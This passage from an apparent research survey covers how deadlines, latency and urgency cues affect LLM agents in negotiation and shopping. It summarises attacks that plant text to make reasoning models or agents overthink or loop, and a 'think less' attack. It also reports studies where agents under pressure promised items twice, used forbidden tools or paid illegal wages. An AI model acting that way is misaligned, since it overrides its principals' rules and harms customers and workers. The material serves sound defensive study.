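| Model | Wins when taking turns | Wins in real time |
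|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

Unlike the "Instruct" versions, the "Thinking" models reason at length before they act. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first of 14 models in the turn-based version and 17th of 18 in real time. The two leagues included different models, so the positions aren't strictly comparable, but the order within both pairs of related models also reversed. In a separate count, the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B made 492 moves per game and the Thinking version made 95.

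GLM-4.6 did well in both versions, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to its fast servers. A strong model can also be fast if its owner pays for good hardware, so one side of a negotiation can have an agent that is both faster and more skilled.

War games and share trading reward an agent for acting first or acting often. They are good models of a race for the last item in stock, but less useful as models of a single offer with a deadline, where answering early has no advantage over answering just before the deadline.

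### Making the target think longer

An attacker can increase the target's latency. Several studies have shown how to make a model reason for longer by putting text where the model will read it.

In *OverThink* (2025), the attacker adds decoy problems to public content, such as a web page, that an application passes to a reasoning model. The model spends effort on the decoys but still gives the expected answer, so its user sees nothing wrong except the delay and the bill. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on one set of reading questions, 27 times on a set of factual questions, and 12.7 times for coding agents. Common defences, such as filtering the text, rewording it, and using software designed to detect planted instructions, did little to stop the attack.

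These are maximums, and a large multiple is easier to reach when the original question needed little reasoning. The same attack might lengthen 3,000 tokens of reasoning about a contract by a much smaller factor. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that a later attack, ReasoningBomb, made reasoning models write about 19,000 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as they write for ordinary queries. At 100 tokens a second, writing that many takes more than three minutes. The survey also describes ThinkTrap, which consumed 50 to 100 times as many tokens as standard requests, and AutoDoS, which reportedly increased a service's response time more than 250-fold.

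Some of these attacks require a lot of access. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a model during training, which a supplier in a one-off negotiation could hardly do. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that is meant to be more practical because it plants contradictory material in the documents that a model searches and needs no access to the model itself. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in a robot's surroundings, but reports that arbitrary text does not reliably slow the robot down.

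An agent can also waste time by taking unnecessary steps. It has to decide that its task is complete before it stops. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text that made agents think they still had work to do. They tested agents built on eight models with 60 tasks that required research and tools. Simple planted text increased the number of steps to 2.33 times the usual number on average. An automated system that adapted the text to each agent increased it to 3.57 times, and to 25 times in the worst case.

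Agents resisted better when a task had an answer they could check, such as a sum, than when it was open-ended. This is a problem for a purchasing agent told to look for a good deal, since there is always another supplier to ask. An instruction to get three quotes and then decide gives it a clearer place to stop. Xu and colleagues suggest having a separate program check whether the task is finished, and keeping an agent's instructions apart from the text it retrieves, but they have not tested either defence. Their tools were simulated, so the step counts may differ on real websites.

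Most of these methods go beyond the deadline attack defined in the first section, because they plant text to manipulate the model. But the boundary isn't sharp. If a supplier's contract gives contradictory delivery dates, the supplier may have intended to slow the buyer's agent, or its lawyer may have made a careless mistake.

### Making the target think less

Sometimes an attacker would rather the target answer quickly than late. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that the company's o1 models were usually harder to manipulate when they reasoned for longer. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers planted instructions in web pages, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most cases.

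"Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" reports tests of an attack called "think less", which tries to make a model reason only briefly so that it is easier to mislead. The attack worked well on o1-mini and much less well on the larger o1-preview. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. An operator can detect this attack by setting an alarm for answers that took unusually little reasoning. The alarm would be less useful in a negotiation, because every legitimate short deadline would also set it off.

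A deadline can have the same effect without any planted text, if the target responds by reasoning less. The OpenAI results suggest that a hurried agent would be easier to mislead with instructions hidden in the quote or on the supplier's website. This is an inference, because the study did not involve deadlines or bargaining. If it holds, the target could lose more from a short deadline than from careless arithmetic alone.

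However, longer reasoning is not always safer. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker that slows a target down may therefore also make its answer worse.

### Combining a slowdown with a deadline

An attacker who can slow an agent down can set a deadline that looks generous and still make the agent miss it. Suppose the supplier in the valve example keeps its quote open for a minute. The purchasing agent needs 47 seconds, including 30 for reasoning, so it has 13 seconds to spare. If something in the quote makes it reason 1.5 times as long, it needs 62 seconds and misses the deadline. Reasoning 6.5 times as long, about the average for ReasoningBomb, would bring the total to 212 seconds. At 46 times,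 the highest figure for OverThink, it would need more than 23 minutes.

So the attacker needs only a small part of the effect these studies report. A smaller effect is harder to detect, because 50% more reasoning on a complicated quote would not look suspicious. Refusing to deal with anyone who sets very short deadlines also becomes a weaker defence, since a minute is a reasonable time for two programs to agree on a price.

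The experiments tested slowdowns and deadlines separately. Xu and colleagues set no deadline, and the OverThink figures are token counts. Barazandeh and colleagues set a deadline, but no attacker tried to slow their models down. The calculation above shows when the valve agent would be late, but not how often a real agent would notice the delay and adapt.

As with an ordinary short deadline, the supplier profits from a late answer only if the target accepts by default. But a rival buyer that wants the last item profits whenever the target is late.

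The simplest defence is a cap on how many tokens or steps an agent may use on one offer. This limits the delay, but the agent may have to answer before it reaches the part of the contract that matters. If the planted text comes first, the agent can use up its whole allowance reading it. It helps to have the agent work in a fixed order, checking the price and its outside option before it reads the rest of the supplier's text.

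## What language-model agents do when a clock is running

An attacker may not need to slow a target down, because many language-model agents let a deadline pass while a good offer is available. Sehgal and colleagues measured how often this happens when two agents negotiate with a real-time deadline.

### A job contract in four to six minutes

In the main experiment, two copies of the same model played a hiring manager and a job candidate who had to settle seven issues, including salary, starting date, location and holiday. Each agent had a private table of what every outcome was worth to it. Their priorities differed on some issues, so both could gain by trading concessions. For example, an early start was worth up to 4,000 points to the manager and a late one only 1,200 to the candidate, while holiday was worth up to 4,000 to the candidate and only 1,200 to the manager. Either agent could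 walk away at any time for an outside option worth 4,500 points.

Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each combination of model, time limit and condition. Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. The clock ran while the models generated text, and the software also deducted speaking time for each message, at 150 words a minute. A typical 93-word message from GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model then behind ChatGPT, therefore used 37 seconds of speaking time. Both agents' instructions included this rule and gave the total time once, at the start. In another condition, each message from the other side also came with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left".

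| Time limit | Deals when agents heard the limit once | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 0% | 8% |
| 300 s | 1% | 33% |
| 360 s | 11% | 56% |

Overall, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could negotiate, since it reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds. In the few that failed, an agent had chosen to walk away. With the time limit, the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they usually had more than the five that were enough under the message limit, but they didn't treat any of them as the last.

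The countdown hardly changed the offers. With or without it, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two agents together, more than twice their combined outside options. A second scenario, about hiring an animator, was much harder. With limits of 360 to 480 seconds, the agents never reached a deal without a countdown and reached one 3% to 5% of the time with it. This is consistent with the first scenario, but there were too few deals to add much evidence.

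Counting speaking time makes sense for an assistant that talks to people, but two programs can exchange text much faster, so Sehgal and colleagues repeated the test without it. With a 30-second limit, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 1% of deals when the limit was stated once and 84% with a countdown. With a 60-second limit the figures were 83% and 96%, and with two minutes or more nearly every negotiation succeeded. The 30-second case is the closest to the valve quote, and it suggests that an agent can lose most of its deals because it lacks a countdown, which any programmer could add.

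### Reminders and mental arithmetic

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the countdown helps by giving the agent information or just by keeping the deadline in view. They replaced it with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, which came with every message from the other side, however much time was left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals with the reminder than with the countdown, and the difference was clearest at 360 seconds. The model could evidently hurry when prompted, but it did not start hurrying at the right time without a prompt.

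Sehgal and colleagues tested three models in two further conditions. In one, every message came with a reminder of the total time allowed, but not of how much was left. In the other, the agents had to estimate the remaining time before each reply. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of deals compared with agents that were told the limit once. The countdown has two figures because the researchers ran it alongside each of the other conditions.

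| Model | Reminder of total time | Own estimate of time left | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28, +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21, +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9, +19 |

The way the agents had to estimate time may explain part of this. They were told to count the words exchanged so far and divide by 2.5 words a second, which leaves out the time a model spends computing. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reasons little, and in the original runs speech took up about 250 of its 300 seconds on average, so its estimate would be roughly right. GPT-5-mini wrote about 1,500 reasoning tokens a message, and speech took up only about half its time, so its estimate would show minutes left when it had almost none.

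Speaking time can't be the whole explanation. Without it, GPT-5-mini closed 95% to 98% of deals when it was told the limit once, but only 21% to 60% when it also had to estimate the time left. Telling an agent to track the time can therefore make it perform worse, so a developer would need to test the instruction on the model in question.

### When thinking uses up the time

The other models varied enormously. These are averages over the three time limits, and the message and token counts come from the negotiations without a countdown:

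| Model | Reasoning tokens per message | Words per message | Messages per negotiation | Deals, limit given once | Deals with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 106 | 5.8 | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0 | 48 | 7.7 | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,498 | 99 | 3.8 | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 65 | 93 | 6.7 | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 1,792 | 141 | 2.5 | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61 | 216 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 3% |
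| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 615 | 153 | 3.3 | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2,555 | 49 | 1.9 | 0% | 3% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gives the cleanest comparison because it was tested with reasoning on and off. Switching reasoning on cut its deal rate from 31% to 0%. The two agents then spoke for a combined total of less than 40 seconds and spent nearly all the rest of their four to six minutes reasoning. Between them they averaged fewer than two messages, an opening offer and at most one reply. A countdown could hardly help, because they had no messages left in which to act on it.

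Long messages caused a similar problem. GPT-5.1 reasoned no more than its chat version but wrote more than twice as much, and each message took 86 seconds to speak. Two programs exchanging messages would mostly avoid this delay, but they would still need time to reason.

Switching reasoning off may not be the answer either. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's last offers were worth only about 9,100 points to the pair, compared with 19,100 with it. The two outside options together were worth 9,000. The values varied so widely that some last messages probably contained no complete proposal, but the gap is still a reason to look at the terms of quick deals as well as how many there are.

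*Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which people had 60 seconds per turn and could get help from an AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in simulations, but it took more than 40 seconds to respond, so the researchers used Flash, which took about 11. Even that delay pushed people towards acting quickly on their own instead of following the advice.

Newer models still have this problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six kinds of video game: OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev, a model built for choosing quickly between given options, which took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each decision, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. *ROAR* (2026), a test with multiplayer shooting games,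 also found that latency can change which agents have the advantage. Like the war game described earlier, though, these games exaggerate how much slowness harms an agent answering a single offer.

Pan and colleagues also found a way to use the slow model's judgment without waiting for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for later games. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2. A slow model could similarly write a purchasing agent's buying rules overnight, but Pan and colleagues did not test this on negotiations.

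### What an attacker could gain

Judging by these results, a supplier that set a short deadline for an agent like GPT-5.1-chat-latest would usually lose the sale, because the agent would keep haggling until the offer lapsed. The supplier would do better to remind the agent of the deadline in every message.

The size of the effect should worry a principal. For offers of equal value, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.4, while an extra 1,000 points for the recipient roughly doubled them. By those estimates, the countdown raised acceptance as much as improving the offer by about 2,650 points, more than half the value of the recipient's outside option. A proposer could in principle have used a countdown, kept those points for itself and had the same chance of a deal.

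But nobody in the experiment was trying to exploit anyone. Accepting was usually right because the offers were generally much better than the outside options. The test software sent the countdown and the urgency reminder to both agents. An attacker can write the same words, but a model may give them less weight when they come from a party that stands to gain from the deal.

A clock in the agent's own software would have saved many of the lost deals. But if the offer is an exploding one, that clock counts down to a deadline the attacker chose, and the agent gets the reminder from a source it trusts. The software could show the time left alongside the reservation value, so that the agent hurries only for offers worth accepting. Sehgal and colleagues did not test such a display.

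### Blindness to elapsed time

Models also lose track of time in tasks other than negotiation. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied whether agents know when information is out of date. For example, an agent should recheck an hour-old share price before quoting it, but it doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth.

Cheng and colleagues wrote conversations in 76 settings, from archives to stock markets, and varied how long the user waited before asking the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent in each case should check again or answer from what it already had. The researchers tested 18 models on the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed. They scored the models so that guessing would earn 50%.

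No model scored much above 55% without timestamps on the messages, or above 65% with them. Most models reacted to the timestamps by checking more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Reasoning barely helped, and the Qwen3 models' written reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

The models also checked more often as conversations got longer, whether or not they could see the time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that they use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old their information is. This fits the hiring negotiations, where the same model handled a limit of five messages almost perfectly and a limit of 300 seconds badly.

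Both kinds of mistake could hurt a purchasing agent. If it relies on yesterday's price from its usual supplier, it will misjudge its outside option. If it rechecks that price a minute after looking it up, it wastes 15 of the 20 seconds it has for the valve quote. An attacker might cause the second mistake by sending many short messages, so that fresh information seems old. This is speculation, since the study had no attacker and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

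A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few of the others. Cheng and colleagues also trained some models further on the human judgments, all of them small open ones, and every one improved greatly. So the weakness seems fixable, though perhaps not by the principal, who usually writes the agent's instructions but can't retrain the model.

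### Breaking rules to meet a deadline

Besides missing deals or accepting poor ones, a hurried agent may break rules. In *BazaarBench*, 20 agents in a simulated second-hand market had to make at least three sales within five simulated days and two purchases within three days. Their instructions also set a payment deadline and a price limit for each purchase. Another 80 agents traded as usual. *BazaarBench* repeated this with five models in three markets and compared the results with runs from the same starting point under ordinary instructions.

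Under this pressure, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, with increases for all five models. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned, and nothing in the new instructions encouraged them to break that rule. The number of double promises that ended in a completed sale rose from 58 to 95. Even so, only 12% of the agents met both targets, compared with 7% of agents that were not given the targets.

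Part of the increase comes from the agents trading more. Deals rose by 32% and double promises by 51%, so attempted double promises went from about 4.9 to 5.6 per 100 deals, a modest change in how carefully the agents made each deal. The agents knew about the deadline, but it didn't reduce their thinking time, because a simulated day lasts as long as the models need.

The pressure in BazaarBench came from the agent's own principal, whose instructions developers train models to follow. A counterpart's deadline may get a much weaker reaction, because it is a claim by an interested party and the agent is free to doubt it. A deadline attack also harms the target's own principal, while a double promise harms other customers first and the principal's reputation later. The principal can prevent the harm from double promises by setting gentler targets, but it has no such control over a stranger's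 ultimatum.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested more dangerous misconduct. It gave 12 models tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, with a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The safe tool always returned an error. Whenever the model gave up or ran out of turns, it received a more insistent message from a more senior sender. When the pressure was a deadline, it shrank from more than six months to less than an hour.

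On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. Individual models ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models knew the rule, since when asked directly they said the tool was off limits in more than 99% of cases. When the tool had a harmless-sounding name, the average under pressure rose to 64.2%, even though the instructions still warned against using it.

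These averages cover six kinds of pressure, including money and threats to replace the agent, so they do not show the effect of a deadline alone. All six increased misuse. The comparison also tends to overstate the effect of pressure, because a run could last up to 156 turns, compared with 12 before the first pressure message. A longer run gives a model more chances to try the other tool when the safe one keeps failing, even without pressure.

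Later work suggests that agents are most likely to break a rule when they cannot reach their goal within it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) put eight models in simulated businesses with rising targets. In one, the final cost target was below the legal minimum wage. Five of the models paid the illegal wage, but none did in a version where the target stayed within the law. Most of the drop in compliance came as soon as the target could no longer be met legally.

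When a deadline leaves too little time for the required checks, an agent can refuse rather than break the rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* gives an example in which no permitted train could meet the deadline, and an agent under low pressure said so and refused. A purchasing agent can likewise report that it could not finish the checks, but only if its principal treats that as an acceptable result.

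### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have let a fast agent choose deadlines in order to exploit a slower one, though several come close. Sehgal and colleagues used a real clock, but they set it themselves and ran the same model on both sides. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) describes attackers that combined small concessions with urgency cues and immediate new proposals, but without a running clock. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets each agent's patience by telling it how much to discount later rounds, and notes that the stated discount can differ from what the principal actually loses by waiting.

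The game in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest existing test of these attacks, though it is not a direct one. Four agents had 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to vote for one of four rooms, knowing that one was harmful. Only one agent knew which, and it could mislead the others. The time limit was the same for every model, so slower models got fewer turns. Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds per turn and typically got 4 turns, while GPT-5.6 Terra took 2.4 seconds and got 13.

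Model speed made surprisingly little difference. Among agents that did not know which room to avoid, the slowest model ended up in it 39% of the time and the fastest 33%, but the second fastest did so only 25% of the time. Among agents that did know, speed had no clear relation to success. Casey and colleagues accepted votes for up to 45 seconds after the announced deadline, which protected slow models from the worst consequences of being late. No agent could set or shorten a deadline, so the result is only weak evidence of what an attacker with that power could achieve.

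A direct test could use something like the valve purchase. A supplier's agent makes offers and sets how long each one stays open, and a buyer's agent has to work out its reservation value from documents and enquiries. Some offers should be better than the buyer's outside option and some worse, so that neither accepting nor refusing everything is a good policy. *LLM-X* (2026), a system for negotiations between personal agents, already has an offer format that includes how long each offer remains valid.

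To separate speed from skill, both agents should run the same model, with software setting how slow each one is. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which the game pauses while a model thinks and the clock then jumps forward by the time the model took. In a negotiation, the software could advance the clock 2 seconds for each supplier reply and 20 for each buyer reply, or not advance it for the buyer's replies. If the buyer's replies took no time on the clock, the buyer would still read that the offer expires in 20 seconds, so any remaining effect would come from the words.

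The main result would be a comparison of four averages. Let D be the supplier's profit per valve when it may set deadlines, and O its profit when all offers stay open. The gain that depends on the buyer's slowness is

(D − O for a slow buyer) − (D − O for an instant buyer).

Suppose deadlines raise the supplier's profit per valve from 30 cents to 45 against a slow buyer, and from 30 to 34 against an instant one. Of the 15 cents gained against the slow buyer, 11 come from its slowness and 4 from the wording or from deterring search. Another version of the test should shuffle the supplier's deadlines at random between offers. If the profit stays the same, short deadlines are enough, and the supplier gains nothing by timing them to the target.

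The test should also vary the buyer's default action and let the supplier play many rounds, so that the supplier can learn how long the buyer takes. It would need to be larger than most of the studies above. If about half of all offers succeed, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in how much deadlines change acceptance requires roughly 800 negotiations per condition, compared with the 100 that Sehgal and colleagues ran for each time limit.

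## How agents respond to first offers and claims of urgency

Some language-model agents accept the first adequate offer they receive, even when others are on the way and waiting would do no harm. This tendency, called first-proposal bias, gives an advantage to the seller that replies fastest. That seller doesn't need to set a deadline, because the buyer's agent stops comparing offers on its own.

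### The first proposal usually wins

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues let AI agents trade in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent has a request, such as a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent can search for businesses, message them, receive proposals that list items and prices, and pay for one. Each business has an agent that answers questions and sends the proposals. Another version of the market replaces the restaurants with contractors.

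An order that meets the whole request is worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable order is worth $22. A customer who pays $10 gains $12 if the restaurant has everything they asked for, but loses $10 if it lacks the live music they wanted. The customer therefore benefits from checking what each business offers.

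The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open models. All of them chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. That ratio of 4.5 is well below the reported range, but it is a rough figure because the percentages could come from as few as 15 purchases.

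The market's rules did not force the agents to hurry. An agent specifies which proposal it is accepting when it pays, so it could have collected several proposals and paid for the best one. This is close to free recall, which only helps an agent that keeps looking after it receives an offer.

No one appears to have published a rerun of this test on 2026 models. Newer models may wait longer, but the evidence on them comes from tests that differ from this one in important ways.

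### Good at comparing, bad at waiting

Many models compare options well when they can see them all at once. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses to test whether agents favour the one listed first in search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, though the same models strongly favoured the first proposal when proposals arrived one after another.

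*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) found something similar with newer models. It gave 28 models 3,600 hotel bookings, each with a choice of two or three hotels. Five small models took the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the others offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, compared the hotels, though some weighed price and quality much more consistently than others.

In a third experiment, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop on a copy of a real online store, using ABxLab, a testing tool they built and described in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Each agent had two product pages open and was instructed to visit both before choosing. When the products had the same price and rating, 13 of the models were sensitive to the order, but they mostly favoured the page they saw second. Being first therefore helps when the agent has not yet seen anything else,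 and isn't attractive in itself.

Stopping early does more harm when the agent has more businesses to choose from. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes them more likely to receive a poor proposal early and accept it.

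Newer models also seem to stop searching too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, in a simulated shop whose owner profits from steering customers to the wrong product. Without steering, the model bought the best product every time. The two most effective tactics were sponsored placement and a biased ranking, which both control what an agent sees first. *CAVEAT* attributes both effects to the agent ending its search too early. The shop's owner chose the order of products, while a business in Magentic Marketplace could get ahead by replying quickly, but both tactics work because of the same habit.

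### What a fast reply can earn

Suppose the purchasing agent in the valve example asks three suppliers for quotes, each equally likely to be anywhere from $8.50 to $9.50 a valve. The cheapest of the three will average $8.75. An agent that always takes the first quote will pay $9.00 on average, which on an order of 1,000 valves is $250 more than taking the cheapest. An agent that sometimes picks the second or third quote does no better if it still ignores the price.

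If the agent accepts any first quote up to its reservation value of $9.30, a supplier that knows it will reply first can ask for the full amount. The agent then pays 55 cents more per valve than the average cheapest quote, even though the supplier has sent no ultimatum and the agent has had as much time as it wanted. Faster reasoning would not help, because the agent's mistake is to stop before the other quotes arrive.

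This example assumes that the agent would take a high first quote as readily as a low one. Bansal and colleagues report how often each proposal won, but not how much worse the first one could be and still win. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured this for products shown side by side, by raising the price of the product listed first until models switched to an identical one listed second. Price-sensitive models switched at a premium of 3.2% or less. GPT-4o mini kept choosing the first product at premiums of up to 14.0%, and Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so at premiums above 80%. The same method would work for proposals that arrive in sequence, and would show how much more a supplier can charge by responding first.

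An agent can resist sales talk and still accept the first proposal it receives. Bansal and colleagues also had businesses add fake awards, invented customer reviews and warnings about competitors to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics best, yet it was one of two models that, in some tests, always took the first proposal. A principal that tests an agent only on misleading advertisements would miss this problem. A market could reduce it by collecting proposals and delivering them together.

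### First offers and the final price

The first offer may influence the price even when an agent keeps bargaining. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models haggling over a camera. The final price was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. This is the anchoring effect, in which an initial number pulls later judgments towards it. The average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

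Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, found a more extreme response to the first offer. They recreated a classic 1962 market experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all run by the same model. Each agent knew its own reservation value and could see every offer made so far. On each turn, the software picked an agent at random and let it post an offer to buy or sell.

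With GPT-5.4, the side that made the first offer opened at many different prices, while the other side almost always opened at exactly its reservation value. For example, a seller that could go no lower than $1.50 would ask for $1.50, leaving itself no profit, even though the rules would have let it ask for $2.50 and come down later. The only exception was when another agent immediately accepted the first offer.

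An agent that opened at its reservation value could still trade at a better price. For example, if a seller asks for $1.50 when a buyer has already offered $1.80, the trade takes place at $1.80. The GPT-5.4 agents usually improved on existing offers by a cent at a time instead of accepting them, and made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round on average, when 6 would have been best for the group.

The more serious risk is that such an opening reveals the agent's limit. If the purchasing agent answered a supplier's first quote with an offer of $9.30, the supplier could accept it. Even if the agent then tried to bargain, the supplier would know how high the agent could go. But a market with 11 traders on each side gives an agent a reason to make an attractive offer quickly, so an agent facing a single supplier might open differently.

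The pattern partly reversed with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. In some runs, the side that went first opened at its reservation value (the worst deal it would accept), and the other side tried to make a profit. An attacker that opens first could gain much less from GPT-5.4 mini than from GPT-5.4.

Agents can also become hurried without outside pressure. Struski and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in the study that showed its reasoning. When the model was about to complete a trade, words such as "immediate" and "waiting" became more common, and words about strategy and profit became rarer. There was no time limit, although the agents knew that each round had a limited number of turns. Struski and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what causes a decision.

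### What a claim of scarcity is worth

A seller can also try to hurry an agent by claiming that stock or time is running out. Experiments on these urgency cues seem to contradict one another. Some find that the cues attract agents, some find almost no effect, and some find that agents avoid products that carry them.

ABxLab provides evidence that claims of urgency work on AI agents. Cherep and colleagues added a line of text below a product's title and measured how much more often agents chose that product. One of the ten lines said the product was "available only for the next hour", and another called it a limited edition. The rest included expert recommendations, claims of popularity and special offers. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials and had 30 people make the same kind of choices for comparison.

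This table shows the average effect of all ten lines, in percentage points. For the two unfavourable lines, such as a warning that the product could not be returned, the figures count choices of the other product.

| Chooser | Products differ in price and rating | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
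| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

When price and rating were equal, each of the ten lines had a significant effect on the models' average choices. A recommendation from the review site Wirecutter had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a claim that the product was a best seller. The two claims of scarcity had weaker effects than these three, so the averages in the table don't show how well an urgency cue works.

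Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found no evidence that claims of low stock made agents more likely to choose a product. Their simulated shop, ACES, showed eight products at a time and randomly put tags such as "Only 3 Remaining" on some of them. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, their estimates imply that the tag lowers that rate to 9.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 9.1% with GPT-4.1 and 7.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the Gemini result is clearly different from no effect. A tag saying that the shop recommended the product raised the rate from 10% to between 20% and 43%.

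Buecheler and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence to one of them and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines. These are some of the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

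| Sentence added to one product | Chosen when prices are equal | Price increase the sentence can offset |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product says that 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the low-stock claim 95% of the time, but a price difference of about $2 on a $130 pair of headphones was enough to cancel the claim's effect. A neutral sentence was worth slightly more. The low-stock claim was worth no more than 2% of the price to any model whose choices the researchers could interpret. It made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose a product, and at equal prices Claude Sonnet chose the one with the claim only 19% of the time.

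A claim of scarcity can break a tie between offers yet have almost no effect when the offers clearly differ. This would explain why the added lines in ABxLab had their largest effects when price and rating were equal. In ACES, the products usually differed in several ways, so a weak cue was unlikely to decide the choice.

In the valve example, $9.60 is about 3.2% more than the $9.30 that the outside option is worth. If the purchasing agent responded like GPT-4o in this test, a low-stock claim would not persuade it to buy the valves once it had worked out the $9.30, but a claim that over 10,000 customers had bought them might. The agent may well respond differently, because Buecheler and colleagues tested only one low-stock sentence, on consumer electronics, and found that results varied considerably between products.

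A study by Jafar Sabbah and Oguz Acar in Harvard Business Review (2026) supports the sceptical view. They tested eight common sales tactics on four models. Scarcity cues had inconsistent or negative effects, and only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. The tactics included countdown timers, according to Martech Futurist's *Marketing's persuasion and measurement systems were built for humans* (2026). Bazaarvoice's *Why AI agents trust reviews* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the effects of timers and scarcity cues varied greatly between them. Bazaarvoice sells review services, so it benefits from the finding about ratings, but it has no obvious stake in the one about timers.

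### Running out of stock and running out of time

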